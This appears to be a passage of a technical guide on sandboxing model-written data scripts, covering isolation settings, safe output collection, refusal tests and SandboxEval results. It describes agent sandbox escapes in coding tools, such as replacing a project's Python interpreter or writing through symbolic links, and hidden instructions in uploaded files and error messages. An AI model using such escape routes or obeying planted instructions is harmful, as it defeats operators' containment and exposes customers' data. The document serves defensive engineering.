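The reporting service can combine these measures into one configuration for the sales-file script. Suppose the service accepts CSV files of up to 50 MB, and the script uses pandas to total orders by month and region. The server that runs the scripts holds no database password and no files except those for current runs.

| Setting | Value | Harm it prevents | What remains |
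|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | New for each run, from a fixed image; deleted afterwards | One run reading or altering the next | Any flaw in the image returns every time |
| Account | An ordinary user, no Linux capabilities, no-new-privileges on | The script acting as administrator | Kernel flaws that ordinary users can exploit |
| Root filesystem | Read-only, with 64 MB of temporary space | Changes to Python or pandas on disk | Changes to pandas in the script's own memory |
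| Input | One read-only file | Reading other files, altering the upload | Hidden instructions in the file |
| Output | One directory, limited to 1 MB | Filling the disk | False or hostile contents |
| Network | No network card, name lookups or metadata service | Sending data out, reaching other machines | Data hidden in the summary |
| Secrets | Three environment variables (search path, language, thread count) and no cloud role | Theft of credentials | The script can still read the customer's data |
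| Memory | 1 GB, with no overflow to disk | Starving other runs | Some unusually large tables fail |
| Processor | One | Slowing other runs | Full use of that processor until the deadline |
| Processes | 128, counting threads; one thread for NumPy | Endless copies of the script | 128 busy threads on one processor |
| Duration | 30 seconds, timed from outside | Endless loops, sleeping scripts | Many short runs, which need a limit per customer |
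| System calls | The short list for pandas scripts | Attacks on rarely used kernel code | Flaws in the permitted calls |
| Outer boundary | gVisor, or a Firecracker microVM with its jailer | A flaw in the script's kernel exposing the host | Flaws in gVisor, Firecracker or KVM |

These numbers are starting points. The company should process its largest real files and set each limit somewhat above the peak usage it measures. Pandas often uses several times a file's size in memory, and gVisor's own threads may count towards the process limit.

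METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs model-written code under similar rules on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, Hawk's strict level removes most of the administrator's powers, stops programs from gaining new ones, applies the runtime's default system-call filter, and uses gVisor or a microVM. On METR's Amazon microVMs, a task that doesn't specify its resources normally gets 2 GB of memory, half a processor and 10 GB of disk. Those defaults have to suit many kinds of task, whereas the sales-file script needs hardly any disk.

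Hawk's strict level makes the ordinary user account and the read-only root filesystem optional, because most tasks aren't designed for either and would fail. The reporting service can use both because it builds its own image for a single job. METR points out that the inner system-call list adds little under gVisor, because the script's calls never reach the host's kernel directly.

Hawk starts a strict run only if it can apply every control, and the reporting service should do the same. If it used a plain container whenever gVisor was missing, the summaries would still be correct, so nobody would notice the change.

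### Collecting the summary

A file that leaves the sandbox can do harm later, when a program outside opens it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes sandbox escapes in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on. In Cursor, for example, an agent could replace the Python interpreter in a project's folder, and an editor extension outside the sandbox would run the replacement while looking for Python installations.

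Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks, but Cursor and OpenAI fixed the reported flaws in their products. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but downgraded them because it considered the attacks difficult to carry out.

The program outside the sandbox can also write to the wrong place. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a flaw in which a sandboxed process could create a symbolic link leading out of the project. When Claude Code's unsandboxed process wrote through that link, it changed a file elsewhere on the computer.

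For these reasons, the reporting service should collect the summary in a fixed order:

1. Stop the sandbox but keep the output directory, which the service created separately for this run. No process can then change the file between the check and its use.
2. Open only the file named `summary.json`, and refuse it if it is a link or anything else that isn't an ordinary file.
3. Read at most 1 MB. Keep at most 64 KB of printed messages, which the limit on the output directory does not cover.
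4. Read the file as JSON and compare it with a fixed form, such as up to 5,000 rows that each have a month, a region and an amount. Reject extra fields. Also reject "NaN" (not a number), which Python's JSON reader accepts by default.
5. Delete the output directory and everything else from the run.

With Firecracker, the script's virtual machine should send the summary through the channel to the host, and the service should stop reading at 1 MB. Mounting the machine's virtual disk on the host would be riskier, because the host's kernel would have to interpret a filesystem that a malicious script could have corrupted.

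The service should never load a pickle from the sandbox. If customers want a chart, the script can return the numbers and the company's own code can draw it.

Valid JSON can still contain hostile text, such as HTML in a region's name, so the website has to show the summary as plain text. If customers can download the summary for Excel, a name that begins with an equals sign may become a formula, so the export should mark such cells as text. The service may also send error messages back to the model so that it can correct the script. These messages could contain new instructions, so the model that reads them should have only the tools it needs to write another script.

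### Checking the result from outside

The program that accepts the summary should run outside the sandbox. The reporting service can add up the file's amount column itself and compare the result with the sum of the summary's rows. This would catch a script that skipped half the orders, but it would miss one that put orders in the wrong region.

Inspect, the evaluation framework built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a similar division. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The institute acknowledges that an agent might one day attack Inspect's Python code through the data it sends back, so a scoring program needs the same strict input checks as the reporting service.

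A test harness should also keep the expected answers away from the code it is grading. It can send the inputs into the sandbox, receive the program's answers as JSON and check them outside the sandbox. When the tests need a container, METR recommends putting them in a separate one with no network, which the trusted harness can still reach by another route.

### Three settings

UK AISI's guidance rates isolation separately for the tools a model can use, the host and the network. A company can therefore strengthen isolation in one of these areas without adopting the strictest level in all three.

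On a personal laptop, saved credentials are usually the most valuable thing the code can reach. Apache Magpie designed its setup around three dangers: an agent that reads a saved login to spare its user a step, a hidden instruction in an incoming report, and keys that a session inherits from its environment. A container that holds only the sales file and has a clean environment addresses all three. The main drawback is having to copy files in and out.

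On Linux, gVisor is worth adding if the files come from other people, because a container escape would expose everything in the home folder. Docker Desktop on Windows and Mac already runs containers in a virtual machine, but it often shares the user's home folder with that machine, so the user should limit which folders are shared. The user should also save results outside any project folder, because an editor or Git might treat files inside one as settings.

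Now suppose the company runs the service only for its own finance team. Everyone on the team is allowed to see the same orders, so leaks between customers are no longer a concern. The company's passwords and internal network still need protection, particularly if the team uploads files from suppliers. A separate server with no secrets and no route to internal systems is the protection most worth paying for, because it limits what escaped code can reach. gVisor adds little work, since it can run the existing container image. The upkeep of microVMs is harder to justify unless the company already uses them.

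A public service needs the full table, preferably with a new microVM for each run. Strangers choose the input, and one escape could expose every customer whose data is on the server. That risk justifies the extra memory and start-up time. The company also needs staff who can install kernel fixes within a day or so, since reports of Copy Fail attacks appeared the day after its disclosure. They should be able to stop all new runs at once and replace any credentials the servers hold.

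Detailed records help after an incident, but keeping them can slow the system down. In METR's strictest Kata configuration, each program waits until the system has recorded its start. On half a processor, this cut program starts from about 410 a second to 35. The sales-file script starts almost no other programs, so its users would hardly notice, but a coding agent that compiles a large project would slow down considerably.

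### Testing by expected refusals

The company also needs evidence that the settings work. A guide from AI Engineer recommends writing each of the sandbox's rules as a checkable claim, along with the evidence it requires. For example, to test the claim that no network traffic leaves the sandbox, a script inside it tries to open an outside connection, and the sandbox passes only if the attempt fails in the expected way.

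| Attempt | Expected result | Check on the test itself |
|---|---|---|
| Read a dummy password file stored on the host | No such file | The service's account can read it |
| List the environment variables | Only the three permitted names | A dummy secret appears when the script runs without the sandbox |
| Contact the company's test server by name and by address | Both fail, and the server and its DNS log record nothing | Both work from an ordinary machine |
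| Change one of pandas' files | "Read-only file system" | The change works in a writable copy of the image |
| Use 2 GB of memory, start 500 processes or write 5 MB of output | Each stops at its limit, and other runs continue | Half the permitted amount works |
| Sleep for a minute | The service ends the run after 30 seconds | A ten-second sleep finishes |
| Return a link, or a row with an extra field | The service rejects the summary | It accepts a correct one |

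The last column is necessary because a broken test looks like a refusal; a script that misspells the server's name, for example, will fail to connect from anywhere. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* warns against accepting one failed request as proof and recommends trying both a name and a fixed address, since a web filter may not cover DNS lookups. The ordinary sales script must also succeed, or a sandbox that refuses everything would pass the test.

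A timeout can mislead in the same way, because it shows that the time limit worked only when a command ran past its deadline. UK AISI separates this case from one in which a request to the sandbox got no answer.

Some tests can wrongly suggest that a working sandbox has failed. Inside gVisor, a script can create a user namespace and write to a control file, which could restart an ordinary Linux machine. Both actions affect only gVisor's imitation of the kernel. In some of METR's microVMs, a scan finds every network port open because a local program accepts each connection before the proxy has reached the destination. To see whether the sandbox has really failed, the company can check the host for changes and the test server for traffic.

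The company should repeat the tests after every upgrade to the kernel, Docker, gVisor, Firecracker or the Python image, and on every type of server it uses. Filters can change quickly; Docker, for example, reversed its `socketcall` rule within two releases. The company should also check the settings that the software actually applied. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* recommends this check before any sensitive run, and says that Hawk does not yet test for escapes automatically before a run.

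Refusal tests can't find flaws that nobody has thought to test for. A server vulnerable to Copy Fail would have passed every test in the table, so the company also has to track its software versions and the security notices for them.

### SandboxEval on Dyff

SandboxEval is a ready-made set of such tests. Rabin and colleagues ran it on Dyff, a platform with settings close to those for the sales-file script. Dyff runs each piece of untrusted code in its own Kubernetes pod under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with time and resource limits. The code receives a read-only copy of its data, and the network rules block everything except a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs.

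| Tests | Number | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | Code could read seven kinds, including environment variables, but not sensors, other users or other users' processes |
| Folders and file details | 9 | Code could read them, mostly within its own container |
| Changes to files | 17 | Code could write only in `/tmp` and `/proc`, and could not change ownership or permissions elsewhere |
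| Outside communication | 8 | Dyff blocked all of them |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Dyff blocked all of them |

The exposed environment variables included keys and network addresses. gVisor could not have prevented the exposure, because Dyff had put those values in the container.

SandboxEval records "denied" whenever a test does not return the expected result, whatever the reason, so it helps to know that the test works where nothing blocks it. When Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on a research laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart the laptop or shut it down. This makes the refusals of those tests on Dyff more convincing.

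Several of the results are inferences because the team wanted to avoid damage. They checked whether the code had permission to change a file instead of changing it, and treated a blocked network as a sign that a flood of web requests would fail. These substitutes are sensible on a shared platform, but the reporting company can attempt the real actions on a disposable test server.

### Choosing between designs

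Published research gives the company little help in choosing between an isolation boundary and a capability-based design. Rashidi's July 2026 survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control or capabilities, but none compares its design with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. These papers therefore don't show which kind stops a given attack more reliably, or how much protection a company gains by using both.

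The designs also do such different jobs that they would be hard to compare fairly. One of the isolation designs separates third-party apps from one another, and another filters the web requests of an agent that uses a browser. Rashidi suggests testing a few designs of each kind against the weakened containers that Marchand and colleagues built. It would take less work to test access-control designs against the commands that Chen and Lin found missing from denylists, since those commands are already known.

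Rashidi wrote the survey alone and acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive. Eight of his 17 categories contain only one paper each, which may mean the subject is new or that he missed other papers. He checked each paper's title, authors and stated contribution but did not repeat any experiments. His claim about missing comparisons applies only to these 39 papers, so a comparison may exist elsewhere.

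A published scoring scale at least makes it easier to describe what a product covers. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how finely someone can adjust it. A strength of 1 means that a program can ignore the rule, 2 that software enforces it, 3 that the kernel enforces it, and 4 that the sandbox doesn't contain the thing to be protected.

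The sales-file configuration would get 4 for the network, because there is no network card. A single overall grade would hide the difference between E2B's 4 for compute isolation and its 1 for credentials, which is low because code can read secrets from its environment variables.

The scale is at version 1.0 and still awaiting community review. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all the published scores come from products' documentation, although the project includes a program for testing a real sandbox. It adds that no layer covers the response to an escape, such as stopping the agent or replacing credentials. The layers also don't cover how outside programs handle a sandbox's results, so a sandbox could score well on all seven while the service that uses it loads pickles from it.

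When two products are used together, georgebuilds takes the higher of their scores at each layer. This assumes that neither product weakens the other, which is often untrue when Claude Code or Codex runs inside a container.
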